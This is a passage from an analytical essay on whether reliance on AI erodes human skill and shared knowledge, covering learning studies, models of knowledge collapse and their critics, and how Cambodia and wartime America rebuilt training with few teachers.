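Participants used the assistant in very different ways, as screen recordings showed:

| What participants did with AI | Number | Average time | Quiz score |
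|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

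Participants who asked the AI only about concepts learned about as much as the group without AI, and took less than three minutes longer than those who had AI write everything. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the better scores may be partly due to better programmers choosing certain approaches. The experiment also lasted only one short session, and more than half of the participants had at least seven years' experience. It shows that people can finish a job with AI without learning from it, but it didn't test how working that way for five years affects a junior.

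Such comparisons are already hard to run. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, about a third of the participants who were told not to use AI used it anyway.

The best-known evidence on people who are already skilled is the colonoscopy study that Grover discusses. After clinics introduced an AI detector that was available only on some days, doctors found fewer precancerous growths on the days without it than they had before its introduction. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* adds that the doctors, who worked in Poland, had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies.

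Critics doubt that the doctors lost skill so quickly. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the detector was introduced, so the doctors may have been more tired. The study also covered only three months before the introduction and three months after it. Yuichi Mori, a co-author, agrees that more studies are needed to confirm the effect. Taking the detector away for several months would help show whether doctors had only become less attentive or had forgotten what to look for, since the less attentive ones should recover much faster.

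Longer use of automation can have clearer effects. Scientific American describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had relied for more than a decade on an automated system that did not use AI. The accountants noticed that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks only after their firm removed the system.

Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that much of today's productivity gain from AI comes from people who built their judgement before AI existed, and who know what to ask and when a confident answer is likely to be wrong. Their success may therefore be a poor guide to how the next generation will do. Bainbridge reported the same worry about automated plants in the 1980s.

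### When AI trains juniors well

In some jobs, AI seems to teach people while they work. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support agents who received suggested replies from an AI system. The agents resolved about 15% more problems on average, and beginners gained the most. When the system broke down, agents who had used it still worked faster than before they had it, so they had apparently learned from the suggestions.

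The system had learned from the conversations of the company's best agents. It could pass on their habits to everyone at once, whereas in Ide's model each expert can train only a few juniors. Ide mentions this possibility but doesn't model it. If AI can do the same for law or surgery, the shortage of training places with the best experts would matter much less. The company would still need some excellent human agents whenever its products changed and the old conversations became useless.

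Gains made with AI don't always last. Shen and Tamkin cite a study of consultants without technical training who could do data science with AI but lost most of that ability without it. The consultants were doing unfamiliar work that they might never need again, whereas support agents handle dozens of similar conversations a day and soon see whether a reply has worked.

Competitive programming offers a harder test, because its main university contest, the ICPC, bans AI. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) looked at online practice records for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among programmers who started in the AI era and reached the ICPC, those whose practice had shifted most toward these signs did better in the contest. However, fewer failed attempts could also mean that a programmer was improving. People who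 had let AI do their practice for them probably never qualified, so the result shows that talented learners can benefit from AI but is weak evidence about the average junior.

The ban gives these programmers a strong reason to learn. Most workplaces provide no comparable reason, because managers see only the finished work, and two juniors can hand in identical code when only one understands it. Rousse and Scapini propose an apprenticeship in which juniors use AI under the guidance of human mentors. A firm could add occasional tests without AI, but it would also have to pay for the mentors' time, a cost that juniors' routine work used to cover.

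### The supply of academic teachers

University teachers also train through a kind of apprenticeship. Doctoral students work on problems that their supervisor considers suitable for a beginner, teach undergraduates, and later supervise students of their own. Some will teach future schoolteachers, since schoolteachers of mathematics or computing usually learn the subject at a university.

AI can now solve many of the problems that supervisors used to give doctoral students. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (October 2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so they may have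 become more pessimistic since.

These are expectations, and people who are worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. Universities also train more mathematicians than they employ, so many could leave before departments ran short of lecturers. Departments would notice the loss sooner if the best students left first. Even if AI proved every theorem, students would still need someone to teach them. Universities have mostly hired mathematicians for their research, so they would have to start hiring people mainly to teach.

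Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026 (*Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*, Business Standard, October 2026). Over two years, these programmes have lost 18% of their undergraduates and 27% of their graduate students, while undergraduate enrolment across all subjects rose slightly. Press reports link the drop to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs, but graduate programmes also depend heavily on international students, so visa policy may explain part of it.

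The field had been growing very fast, so it could lose many students and still have enough future teachers. The fall in graduate enrolment is more worrying than the fall among undergraduates, because lecturers come from doctoral programmes and most graduate students are much closer to that stage. Students who started a first degree in 2026 are unlikely to become lecturers before the mid-2030s. If too few of them choose to, the shortage will follow about a decade of smaller classes in which universities seemed to need fewer lecturers.

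## Economic models in which lost knowledge does not recover

Many losses of skill should correct themselves, because a skill usually pays better as it gets rarer. A shortage of lecturers, for example, could end within a few years as universities raise the pay and more students stay on for doctorates. But losses can also compound if each drop in knowledge makes people less willing or less able to learn. A society then has a tipping point, a level of knowledge above which it recovers from losses and below which it keeps losing more. Henrich's critical population size is one example. Ide's model has no tipping point, because automation in it only slows the growth of skill.

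*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes how AI could push a society past a tipping point into "knowledge collapse", a stable state in which shared human knowledge has fallen to nothing.

### Why people stop learning

Acemoglu and colleagues' model has two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how pneumonia looks on an X-ray, is useful to everybody. Context-specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms and history, concerns a single case. The two are complements, so each is worth more when people have more of the other. They also assume that context-specific knowledge is worth nothing on its own, because a doctor who observes every symptom still can't treat a disease that nobody understands.

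People acquire both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. A radiologist who puzzles over an odd shadow finds out what is wrong with the patient and also learns a little about such shadows in general, which eventually reaches colleagues. The radiologist makes the effort for the patient, and the benefit to colleagues is a by-product. If an AI system reads each patient's X-ray well, radiologists lose most of their private reason to make this effort, and their colleagues no longer get the general knowledge it produced.

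General knowledge needs constant replacement as new diseases appear and hospitals buy new scanners. When effort falls, the stock of general knowledge shrinks. This makes effort even less worthwhile, because studying a patient closely is less useful without the general knowledge to interpret the findings.

### Where the tipping point lies

Time in the model runs in periods, each with a new group of people who inherit all the general knowledge there is. The stock in the next period is

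Xₜ₊₁ = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(Xₜ + Ceₜ))

- X is the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely people know the general facts.
- e is the effort each person puts into learning.
- C is how much general knowledge a unit of effort adds for everyone. It is larger when more people share what they learn.
- Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. However hard people work, X can't exceed 1/Σ².

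Whether a loss corrects itself depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. Suppose a small stock of knowledge halves. People then need only a quarter of the previous effort to maintain it, but the reward for effort has fallen to about 71% of its previous level. Knowledge grows again if the elasticity is below 4, because effort then stays above the quarter needed. For example, effort falls to half with an elasticity of 2, but to a sixteenth with an elasticity of 8, in which case knowledge keeps shrinking.

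Below 4, more accurate AI lowers the level at which knowledge settles, but a society with any knowledge still returns to that level. Above 4, the outcome also depends on how accurate the AI is. Up to a certain accuracy, knowledge settles either at a high level or at zero, depending on whether it starts above or below a tipping point between them. Beyond that accuracy, the high level no longer exists, and knowledge falls to zero from any starting point.

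The table shows an example with invented values. It uses an elasticity of 8, measures knowledge as a percentage of the highest possible level, and ignores diminishing returns to a person's own effort. The AI system reduces the reward for effort by 10%, which cuts effort by 57% at any given level of knowledge.

| Knowledge now | Next period without AI | Next period with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 17 |
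| 30 | 29 | 26 |
| 40 | 42 | 35 |
| 50 | 55 | 44 |
| 60 | 65 | 54 |
| 70 | 74 | 62 |
| 80 | 80 | 68 |
| 90 | 84 | 74 |

Without AI, knowledge falls towards zero if it starts below about 33 and moves towards 80 if it starts above that. On a graph of next period's knowledge against this period's, the curve is S-shaped and crosses the diagonal at zero, 33 and 80. With AI, the whole curve lies below the diagonal, so knowledge falls towards zero wherever it starts.

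A society whose knowledge starts at 80 and that adopts this AI is down to 38 after six periods and 28 after eight. If it gives up AI after six periods, its knowledge slowly climbs back to 80. But if it waits until the eighth, its knowledge keeps falling, because 28 is below the tipping point.

These results are very sensitive to the elasticity. With an elasticity of 8, AI that took away 4.5% of the reward would also cause collapse. With an elasticity of 2, taking away 10% would cut effort by only 19% at a given level of knowledge, and there would be no tipping point. An elasticity above 4 is high for labour economics, where most estimates of how working hours respond to pay are below 1. Field experiments have also found that higher pay barely makes people work faster but makes them much more willing to do extra work, so the elasticity depends on what counts as effort. None of this research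 measured how hard people study when AI can give them the answer.

Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT centre that published the paper, adds that learning is "sticky" in professions with mandatory training, so AI erodes shared knowledge there without eliminating it. Most countries require teachers to train, but this is reassuring only if trainees write their own lesson plans for the course instead of having a chatbot do it.

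### Limiting the accuracy of AI

In this model, moderately accurate AI improves decisions by more than it damages shared knowledge, but very accurate AI leaves people worse off in the long run because the damage outweighs the improvement. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a regulator who can "garble" AI recommendations by adding random errors to them. Under the best policy they find, the regulator first suppresses the recommendations completely, so that people have to learn for themselves. Once general knowledge has recovered enough, the regulator allows AI again but permanently caps its accuracy.

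The temporary ban works only if knowledge is still above the tipping point that applies without AI. In the example, it would succeed after six periods and fail after eight. A regulator would have to know where the tipping point is and how much people still know, and nobody has measured either. The gap between the best accuracy and the accuracy that causes collapse may also be small. In very large communities, the best accuracy approaches a fixed fraction of the accuracy that causes collapse, about 89% for an elasticity of 8.

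Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider limiting AI accuracy politically infeasible, because no company wants to make its own product worse and a country that acts alone falls behind the others. They accept that individual sectors could set such limits, since some professions already restrict how people give advice. Education may be one of the easier sectors, since tools such as GPT Tutor are already designed to withhold answers.

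Kallel and El Louadi would rather strengthen the institutions that collect and check human knowledge, such as universities and professional bodies. Acemoglu and colleagues find that sharing knowledge better raises welfare whatever the elasticity. Better sharing also requires no agreement between governments.

### Older experts who pass on what they know

The literary scholar Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is alike. They all learn only to make their own decisions, and nobody's main job is general knowledge. Robbins compares this with research on human evolution by the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues. In every population they studied, about a third of adult women were past childbearing age and still productive, and much of these women's work went into helping younger relatives. Older experts in a profession have a similar role,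 passing on knowledge out of concern for their juniors or their own reputation, so a machine that reads X-rays doesn't remove their reason to teach.

In the model, such people would add a fixed inflow of general knowledge, τ, in every period:

Xₜ₊₁ = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(Xₜ + Ceₜ + τ))

Even if knowledge is zero and nobody makes any effort, the next period's stock of knowledge is still positive, so complete collapse is no longer a stable state. Robbins points out that Acemoglu and colleagues already derive this result in their paper for "synthetic data", new knowledge that AI generates by itself. Robbins applies the same mathematics to people.

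Teachers are the obvious example of such people, since they are paid to pass on general knowledge whether or not their pupils see the point of it. This implies that delegating teaching could remove the stabiliser, though neither Robbins nor Acemoglu and colleagues draw that conclusion. AI that reads X-rays weakens the motive to learn radiology, and if it also teaches radiology, it could end the inflow that would have kept some knowledge alive despite the weaker motive.

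The inflow is less independent than Robbins suggests, however, because today's older experts were once young learners who made the effort. If the young stop learning, the inflow will end when the present experts stop working, perhaps in thirty years. Older experts can therefore only delay a collapse unless at least a few young people keep learning.

### How large the inflow must be

Even a small inflow of knowledge from teachers can make an otherwise permanent loss reversible. Suppose that, in the worked example, teachers add 1% of the general knowledge that learners used to generate when the stock was at 80. With the AI in use, knowledge now settles at about 18 instead of falling to zero. If the society later gives up the AI, knowledge climbs back to about 80, although this takes more than thirty periods.

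Keeping knowledge high while AI is in use takes a much larger inflow. Holding it at 50 would require about 6% of what learners used to generate, and holding it at 80 would require 57%. A few dedicated experts might therefore be enough to keep recovery possible, but not to keep a whole profession competent in the meantime.

This calculation probably understates the importance of teachers, because people in the model inherit all existing knowledge without being taught. Knowledge goes out of date but never gets lost between generations. Suppose instead that each generation passes on only 80% of its knowledge. If a small stock then halves, the effort needed to maintain it also halves, instead of falling to a quarter, so collapse becomes possible at any elasticity above 2. If learners make no effort, a 1% inflow supports knowledge at about 9, compared with 16 when everything is passed on.

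AI could supply some of this inflow. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that it can generate real knowledge where a computer can check the results, as in games, algorithm design and formal proofs. The hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 suggest that AI now generates a lot of this knowledge, at least in mathematics. But in the model, X is what people know, so a proof adds to X only if people learn from it.

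An AI tutor might help people to do this, and could also pass more existing knowledge to each generation. The trials in Ghana and at Harvard suggest that some can. While such tutors are working, losing human teachers might do little damage to what people know. But if the tutors became unavailable after the human teachers had gone, the society would lose its only remaining inflow of knowledge.

Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model so that more accurate AI also pools general knowledge more effectively. They find that general knowledge still shrinks towards zero as accuracy rises, unless the pooling improves fast enough to outweigh the loss of effort.

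### What the critics would test

One objection in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* is that collapse depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary widely. Doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect, so they won't stop learning just because a machine answers well, whereas people who study only to get a task done may stop quickly. An average would hide this difference. A society could lose its knowledge in some fields and keep it in others, and the fields that kept it could help rebuild the rest.

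They also question the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, citing AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures as a counterexample. That assumption is the weakest part of the basic model, and it has become weaker as AI has improved. They are less persuasive when they point out that earlier alarms, such as Socrates' fear that writing would ruin people's memories, proved exaggerated, because, as they acknowledge, writing mostly stored what people had worked out, while AI can do the reasoning itself.

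The most direct evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, questions there fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. The drop is consistent with people having stopped producing shared knowledge, but they may instead have moved the same discussions to private chats, where researchers can't see them. To measure the elasticity, Kallel and El Louadi suggest following teams that receive AI at different times and recording how much each still contributes in public.

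In the basic model that Acemoglu and colleagues analyse, AI stays exactly as accurate after shared knowledge collapses, but its recommendations become useless because people no longer have the general knowledge to apply them. The critics instead expect the recommendations themselves to get worse in fields where shared knowledge has collapsed, and treat this as the theory's most distinctive prediction. One of their proposed tests looks for that decline, but failing to find it would count only against their own version of the theory.

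### Delegation, skill and the way back

A society's knowledge can also decline because individuals get used to relying on AI. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a learner who faces a long series of similar tasks and can do each one alone or hand it to AI. Let θ be the learner's skill, from 0 to 1, and p the share of tasks that the learner delegates. They change over time as follows:

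dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

Here a is the AI's skill, Δ is how fast the learner forgets without practice, and κ is how quickly habits change. In the first equation, skill grows with practice and fades with delegation. In the second, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and less when it is worse.

If p never changed, skill would settle at the same level from any starting point. When p responds to results, there are two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. Between them is a saddle point, an equilibrium that learners approach along some directions and move away from along others. The paths that lead into the saddle point form a boundary, and learners who start very close together but on opposite sides of it end up with opposite outcomes.

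At the saddle, the learner is exactly as good as the AI and delegates a share (1 − a)/(1 − a + Δa) of the tasks, where a is the AI's skill. This share is the most that a learner who matches the AI can delegate and still reach full skill. With Δ = 2, it is 33% when the AI's skill is 0.5 and about 5% when it is 0.9.

If people stop delegating and p stays at zero, the first equation becomes θ(1 − θ)², which is positive for any skill between 0 and 1, so the learner recovers from any positive level. Climbing back to 0.5 takes less than twice as long from a skill of 0.01 as from 0.1. The saddle makes it hard for people to return to practice on their own while AI is available, but the loss isn't permanent if something makes them practise again.

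Even this recovery may depend on teachers. The learner improves through feedback from an outside evaluator, which Huang and Vishnoi say could be a teacher, a benchmark or a grader. A country that had delegated teaching might have no person left who could give that feedback. In an extension of the model, learning from AI's answers raises the low-skill outcome above zero, but learners who delegate heavily still end up at that outcome.

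*Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) models the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, which people maintain by diagnosing and experimenting for themselves. In the model, once this ability falls below a certain level, it keeps declining even after AI use returns to zero. With Battu's illustrative values, that level is about 5% of the maximum. If AI use stopped, an organisation above this level would recover, but one below it would need retraining or apprenticeships to get back above it.

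The two models differ mainly in how quickly a badly depleted skill recovers. In Huang and Vishnoi's equations, a learner with a tenth of the skill regains it at roughly a tenth of the speed, while in Battu's illustration, an organisation with a tenth of the ability rebuilds at roughly a hundredth of the speed, which may be too slow to keep up with forgetting. Battu justifies the slower rate on the grounds that rebuilding needs mentors, institutional memory and some existing competence. This assumption is close to the first step of the five-step argument, so the model shows what follows if that step is true but isn't independent evidence for it.

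### Which numbers come from data

None of these papers has found a tipping point in data. Acemoglu and colleagues call their analysis "purely theoretical", and Battu uses illustrative values. Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate their parameters from records of repeated tasks, but demonstrate the method on made-up figures.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, come closest to using real data. They set the speed of forgetting in a similar model to match studies of schoolwork, colonoscopy, navigation and flying. Each setting has one observed decline and one adjustable forgetting rate, so a close match is guaranteed and doesn't test the model. The education figure is also questionable. It comes from the 17% gap in exam scores between Turkish pupils who used GPT Base and those who used books, which mostly reflects how much the pupils learned during the sessions rather than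 how fast they forgot what they already knew.

Park and colleagues also fitted the model to 102 national mathematics results from PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, across 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They used the share of people online as a measure of delegation. The fit is close, but going online isn't the same as delegating mathematics, and they accept that they can't show causation. They say that present evidence supports their rates of decline but not the existence of a threshold.

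Their warning that it could take centuries to recover from a decade of delegation has even less support. It depends on a small term for how well education and training work once a skill has almost gone. This is the most important number for a country that has lost its teachers, but they had no data for it and assumed its value. When they raised it from 0.01 to 0.25, recovery took 28 units of time instead of 78.

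The evidence in two other modeling papers is similarly limited. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) calibrates its model to Wikipedia before and after ChatGPT and shows AI content growing faster, but its tipping points come from simulations. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews studies that link heavier AI use to weaker critical thinking at a single point in time, and concludes that they don't establish a decline in skill.

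Researchers could estimate how teaching affects the speed of recovery without waiting for an AI-related collapse. They would need cases in which institutions rebuilt the same skill from different numbers of surviving teachers. The evidence would support Huang and Vishnoi's version if the number of competent people grew by a similar percentage each year whether ten teachers had survived or a thousand. It would support Battu's if growth was much slower after the heaviest losses, or never started.

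## Rebuilding from few teachers: Cambodia after 1979 and American wartime training

Cambodia and the United States have both had to train people quickly with too few teachers. Cambodia rebuilt its schools after 1979, having lost most of its teachers during nearly four years of rule by the Khmer Rouge, a communist movement. The United States expanded its arms factories from 1940 with many skilled workers but not enough people who could train beginners. Cambodia lacked practitioners as well as teachers, so comparing the two gives some idea of how much harder recovery is when both are scarce. No historical case, however, cleanly tests how recovery depends on the number of surviving teachers.

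### How many Cambodian teachers survived

Before 1975 Cambodia had 5,275 primary schools, 146 secondary schools and nine institutions of higher education, according to *Review of Changes of Education Policy for Development in Cambodia* (Pov and Kawai, 2020). The Khmer Rouge put most children to work in the fields. Some children had an hour or two of lessons a day from peasants who had little education themselves. Between one and two million people died before Vietnamese troops took Phnom Penh in January 1979.

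The usual estimate is that the Khmer Rouge killed 75% of all teachers, professors and education administrators. Clayton's *Education Under Occupation* (1999) cites this figure from sources that include Cambodia's Ministry of Education. *Education*, from the US Library of Congress's Country Studies, gives its own count and a much lower one from Soviet sources. Pov and Kawai take a higher figure from the historian Michael Vickery.

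| Teachers before | Teachers after | Share left | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20,000 | About 5,000 | Under 25% | Country Studies |
| 24,336 | 2,974 | 12% | Soviet sources, in Country Studies |
| Nearly 25,000 | 7,000 who returned to teaching in 1979 | 28% | Vickery, in Pov and Kawai |

Some of these numbers come from people who had reason to exaggerate. In the footnotes to *Building the New Cambodia* (1998), Clayton traces estimates to unnamed Soviet sources and to the government that Vietnam installed in 1979, which was hostile to the Khmer Rouge. He also notes that Vickery and David Ayres, who has written a history of Cambodian education, think the violence varied widely by region and over time.

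Another estimate, often given alongside the 75%, is that 67% of school pupils died. That would be more than twice the death rate of the whole population, even if two million of Cambodia's seven million people died. The Khmer Rouge were suspicious of educated adults, but that does not obviously explain such a high death rate among schoolchildren. The 67% figure is probably too high, and the 75% for teachers may be as well.

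Vickery's count is the most useful because it covers people who came back to teach. If 7,000 of nearly 25,000 teachers returned, at most 72% died, and fewer if some had fled abroad or found other work. A starting point of 5,000 to 7,000 teachers seems reasonable, with the Soviet figure as a low extreme.

Losses seem to have been heaviest among those best placed to train other teachers. In the Soviet figures, 13% of primary teachers survived but only 7% of university instructors did. Pov and Kawai, citing Clayton, give a similar figure for the University of Phnom Penh, where 87 of 1,000 academics and intellectuals survived.

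### Recruiting anyone who could read

The new government appealed to all surviving teachers, and to anyone else who could read, to teach those who couldn't. In Dy and Ninomiya's *Basic Education in Cambodia* (2003), an official who had worked on teacher training since 1979 recalls classes in the open air and slogans that called teaching a way of loving the nation. Teachers needed no licence. The official says the aim was to open schools, and "we didn't care about quality."

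According to the Phnom Penh Post, another slogan for the method was "Those who know more teach those who know less", and those who know less would teach people who knew even less. In *Teaching Genocide in Cambodia*, the Cambodian researcher Khamboly Dy writes that the strategy was for people who could read to teach "the semi-illiterate", who would then teach those who couldn't read at all.

New teachers took a course of one to three months before the school year began in the autumn. By 1984 more than 40,000 people had completed one, about six for every teacher who had returned in 1979. Even if only the 2,974 survivors in the Soviet figures had been available to teach the courses, each would have needed to train about 13 people over five years, which is feasible when a course lasts at most three months. The number of survivors therefore did little to limit the number of new teachers, as the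 rebuilding formula predicts when rounds of training are short.

Pupils returned just as fast. *Primary School Leadership in Cambodia* (Kheang et al., 2018) reports that primary enrolment rose from about 0.2 million to 1.6 million in the decade after 1979. It had been about a million at the end of the 1960s. By the early 1980s Cambodia had recruited some 37,000 teachers for just over a million pupils at all levels, or about 27 pupils per teacher. The teaching workforce was then larger than before the war.

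According to Dy, only about 10% of those 37,000, or about 3,700 people, had formal qualifications. That is fewer than the 5,000 to 7,000 who had probably taught before, so some of the experienced teachers must have been unqualified too. Pov and Kawai report that about 1% of primary teachers had finished high school and 60% had only eight years of education. Many teachers were also searching for missing relatives or struggling to feed themselves, and Dy writes that most could not concentrate on their work.

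Following Cambodia's slogan meant accepting that some skill would be lost at every step, as in the earlier illustration where each learner acquired only 80% of the teacher's skill. That was probably sensible for literacy, because someone who reads haltingly can still teach a child the alphabet, and most children would otherwise have had no school. It would be a bad way to train surgeons, and Cambodia didn't train its doctors this way.

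### Where the trainers of teachers came from

Cambodians did most of the teaching in primary schools, but the education ministry had only a few officials, with little experience. Dy writes that it depended heavily on Vietnamese advisers to recruit and train teachers and to develop the curriculum. Historians disagree on how many advisers came.

Higher education relied on foreigners much more directly. When the Teachers' Training College reopened in July 1980 to train high school teachers, about 40 Vietnamese professors taught there. Their first students were survivors who had started university in Cambodia before 1975. In 1981 the college sent 16 graduates to Vietnam for further study. They returned in 1983 and joined the staff, along with other graduates who had trained at home. By 1987 Cambodians had replaced all the Vietnamese professors, and by 1990, 2,196 senior secondary teachers had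 graduated.

Clayton describes how several other institutions managed the same transition, and they differed a lot in how long it took:

| Institution | Opened | Foreign teachers | When Cambodians took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty of Medicine, Dentistry and Pharmacy | December 1979 | 10 to 20 Vietnamese doctors | 1983 |
| Teachers' Training College | July 1980 | About 40 Vietnamese | 1987 |
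| Technical Institute | September 1981 | About 56 Soviet | Not by 1989 |
| Economics Institute | September 1984 | 35 to 40 Vietnamese | Partly, from 1986 |
| Agricultural Institute | January 1985 | About 56 Soviet | Not by 1989 |

These three institutions are the closest the Cambodian record comes to a comparison of different starting points. The medical faculty had a few surviving doctors and some students who had begun their training before 1975, and Cambodians could staff it fully within four years. The teachers' college, which also had such students, took seven years. Clayton mentions no similar head start at the Technical Institute, where the Cambodians sent abroad for advanced training had still not joined the staff after eight years.

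The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only five institutions, which taught different subjects. The Technical Institute's courses lasted five years, so its first graduates can't have finished before 1986. Its future lecturers went to the Soviet Union and had to learn Russian first. The Agricultural Institute opened only in 1985 and its course took four and a half years, so its first students can barely have finished by the time the Vietnamese occupation ended in 1989.

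When Clayton asked one Cambodian educator whether Cambodians could have rebuilt higher education by themselves, the educator said no, because they had no trained staff. Another told Clayton, "we had to wait for someone to come and help us". Their testimony supports the first step of the five-step argument, that relearning needs people who can teach, at least for university subjects. They knew firsthand how few colleagues they had. But they can only guess what would have happened without Vietnamese help, and nobody tried leaving the half-trained medical students to work from books with the few Cambodian doctors.

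Cambodia also doesn't settle whether a badly depleted skill recovers more slowly, a point on which Battu's model differs from Huang and Vishnoi's. The number of teachers grew quickly from a very low base, so there is no sign of a threshold below which growth stops. But an organisation below the threshold in Battu's model can still recover if outsiders retrain it, and Vietnam did that for Cambodia.

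The outside teachers had their own aims. Vietnam wanted a communist ally, and its advisers drafted a policy for the Cambodian ministry that put political training ahead of technical training. Students had to take five political courses, and at least some slept through them. Schools adopted the Vietnamese structure of ten grades and used textbooks in Vietnamese until a Cambodian press could print them in Khmer. Western countries and China opposed the occupation and withheld development aid, so Cambodia had little choice about whom to learn from. A country that had lost its teachers to AI might have to accept similar conditions from whoever still had teachers.

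### How long the gap lasted

Within about five years, Cambodia had more teachers than before the war, but the teachers' own education took much longer to improve. In the mid-1990s the education minister, Tol Lah, told the Phnom Penh Post that 40 to 50% of primary teachers had never finished secondary school. About 5% hadn't finished primary school. That suggests a big improvement since the start of the rebuilding, when 1% had completed high school, though Tol Lah may have meant only the lower years of secondary school.

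Some delay was unavoidable because the new teachers had to come from the new schools. According to Pov and Kawai, people who had finished seven grades could become teachers after one year of training, but those who had finished all ten trained for three to four years. A six-year-old who started school in 1979 would have completed ten grades in 1989 and qualified as a teacher in 1992 or 1993. Many of that child's teachers had trained for three months or less. Few pupils completed all ten grades. In 1998–99, according to Dy and Ninomiya, enrolment in upper secondary school was equal to 8.7% of the age group.

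Donors tried to improve the skills of working teachers. In the mid-1990s the European Union began a correspondence course for about 3,000 primary teachers, and planned to train 650 trainers of teachers, administrators and head teachers. Anne Dykstra of UNICEF expected that creating a solid education system would take 20 to 30 years, until between 2015 and 2025.

The World Bank's *Teaching Quality in Cambodia’s Primary Education* (2025) reports that teaching has become a much more attractive profession. Starting pay for primary teachers, adjusted for inflation, more than tripled between 2013 and 2019, and half of the trainees between 2014 and 2024 came from the top tenth of candidates in the school-leaving exam. But observers found that teaching methods had changed very little between 2012 and 2024, and teachers' scores on a maths test were only slightly better. About 19% of the workforce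 had received only minimal training.

One explanation is that new teachers copy the people who train them. If trainers and older colleagues learned to teach in the emergency schools of the 1980s, even a bright recruit may pick up the same methods. NEP Cambodia's *Pathways to Success* also reports that 13% of the staff at regional teacher training centres have no bachelor's degree. If this explanation is right, it has serious implications for the five-step argument, because it means a loss of teaching skill can persist for more than forty years after the number of teachers has recovered.

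There are more ordinary explanations, however. The World Bank found that 84% of primary teachers have a second job and that most work only half the day for their school. According to its press release, *Optimizing Instruction Time and Improving Teaching for Better Learning in Cambodia* (2025), second jobs leave teachers less time and energy for their pupils. A teacher who has to be at another job by noon might teach in the old way even after excellent training.

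It is also unclear whether teaching was much better before the Khmer Rouge. Ayres argues in *Anatomy of a Crisis* that Cambodia's education crisis began before 1975 and that the Khmer Rouge don't fully explain it. In the late 1950s, according to a source that Kheang and colleagues cite, only about 5% of teachers had 13 years of schooling and a year of teacher training, while the rest had finished only primary school. By that crude measure, the primary teachers of the mid-1990s were better educated than those of the 1950s. Standards probably rose during the 1960s, when the government opened training colleges and raised teachers' pay. But nobody seems to have measured how well people taught then, so it is impossible to tell how much of today's weakness in teaching is left over from the killings.

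### Teaching American supervisors to teach

American factories in 1940 needed huge numbers of new workers, but the people who could have trained them were out of practice at teaching. The War Manpower Commission's *More Production Through Training* (1943) mentions a "lack of apprentice training during the past 10 years", the decade of the Great Depression. Skilled workers had kept working, but many had taken on few learners or none.

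In August 1940 the US government set up Training Within Industry, a programme to help firms train people on the job. Companies lent it much of its staff. The heads of its 22 district offices included employees of Westinghouse, Sears Roebuck and the grocery chain Kroger, and each office had at least ten consultants. The programme's best-known course, Job Instruction, taught supervisors how to teach. Other courses covered improving work methods and handling staff.

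Job Instruction took ten hours, in five sessions of two hours, and a group had about ten supervisors. In the first session the trainer explained in words how to tie an underwriter's knot, which electricians use to stop a cord from pulling out of a fitting. The volunteer usually couldn't tie it. The trainer then tied the knot for a second volunteer without explaining anything, and this person usually failed too. Then the trainer taught the knot properly, in four steps:

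1. **Prepare the worker.** Put the learner at ease and find out what he or she already knows about the job.
2. **Present the operation.** Explain and demonstrate one stage at a time, and stress the key points, which are the details that make the job succeed, keep the worker safe or make the work easier.
3. **Try out performance.** Have the learner do the job, then do it again while explaining the key points. Correct mistakes, and continue until the learner clearly understands.
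4. **Follow up.** Let the learner work alone, name someone to ask for help, and check less often as time goes on.

In the other sessions, each supervisor taught a real job from their own department while the group watched and criticised. Supervisors first had to write down the job's stages and key points, which was often the hard part because skilled people do many things without noticing. A machinist may hold a part at a slight angle and never have thought about why. Writing down the job made the machinist notice the angle and describe it, so that a beginner didn't have to discover it. Job Instruction thus quickly turned some tacit knowledge into something teachable, but it only worked with someone who already had the knowledge.

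### The pyramid of trainers

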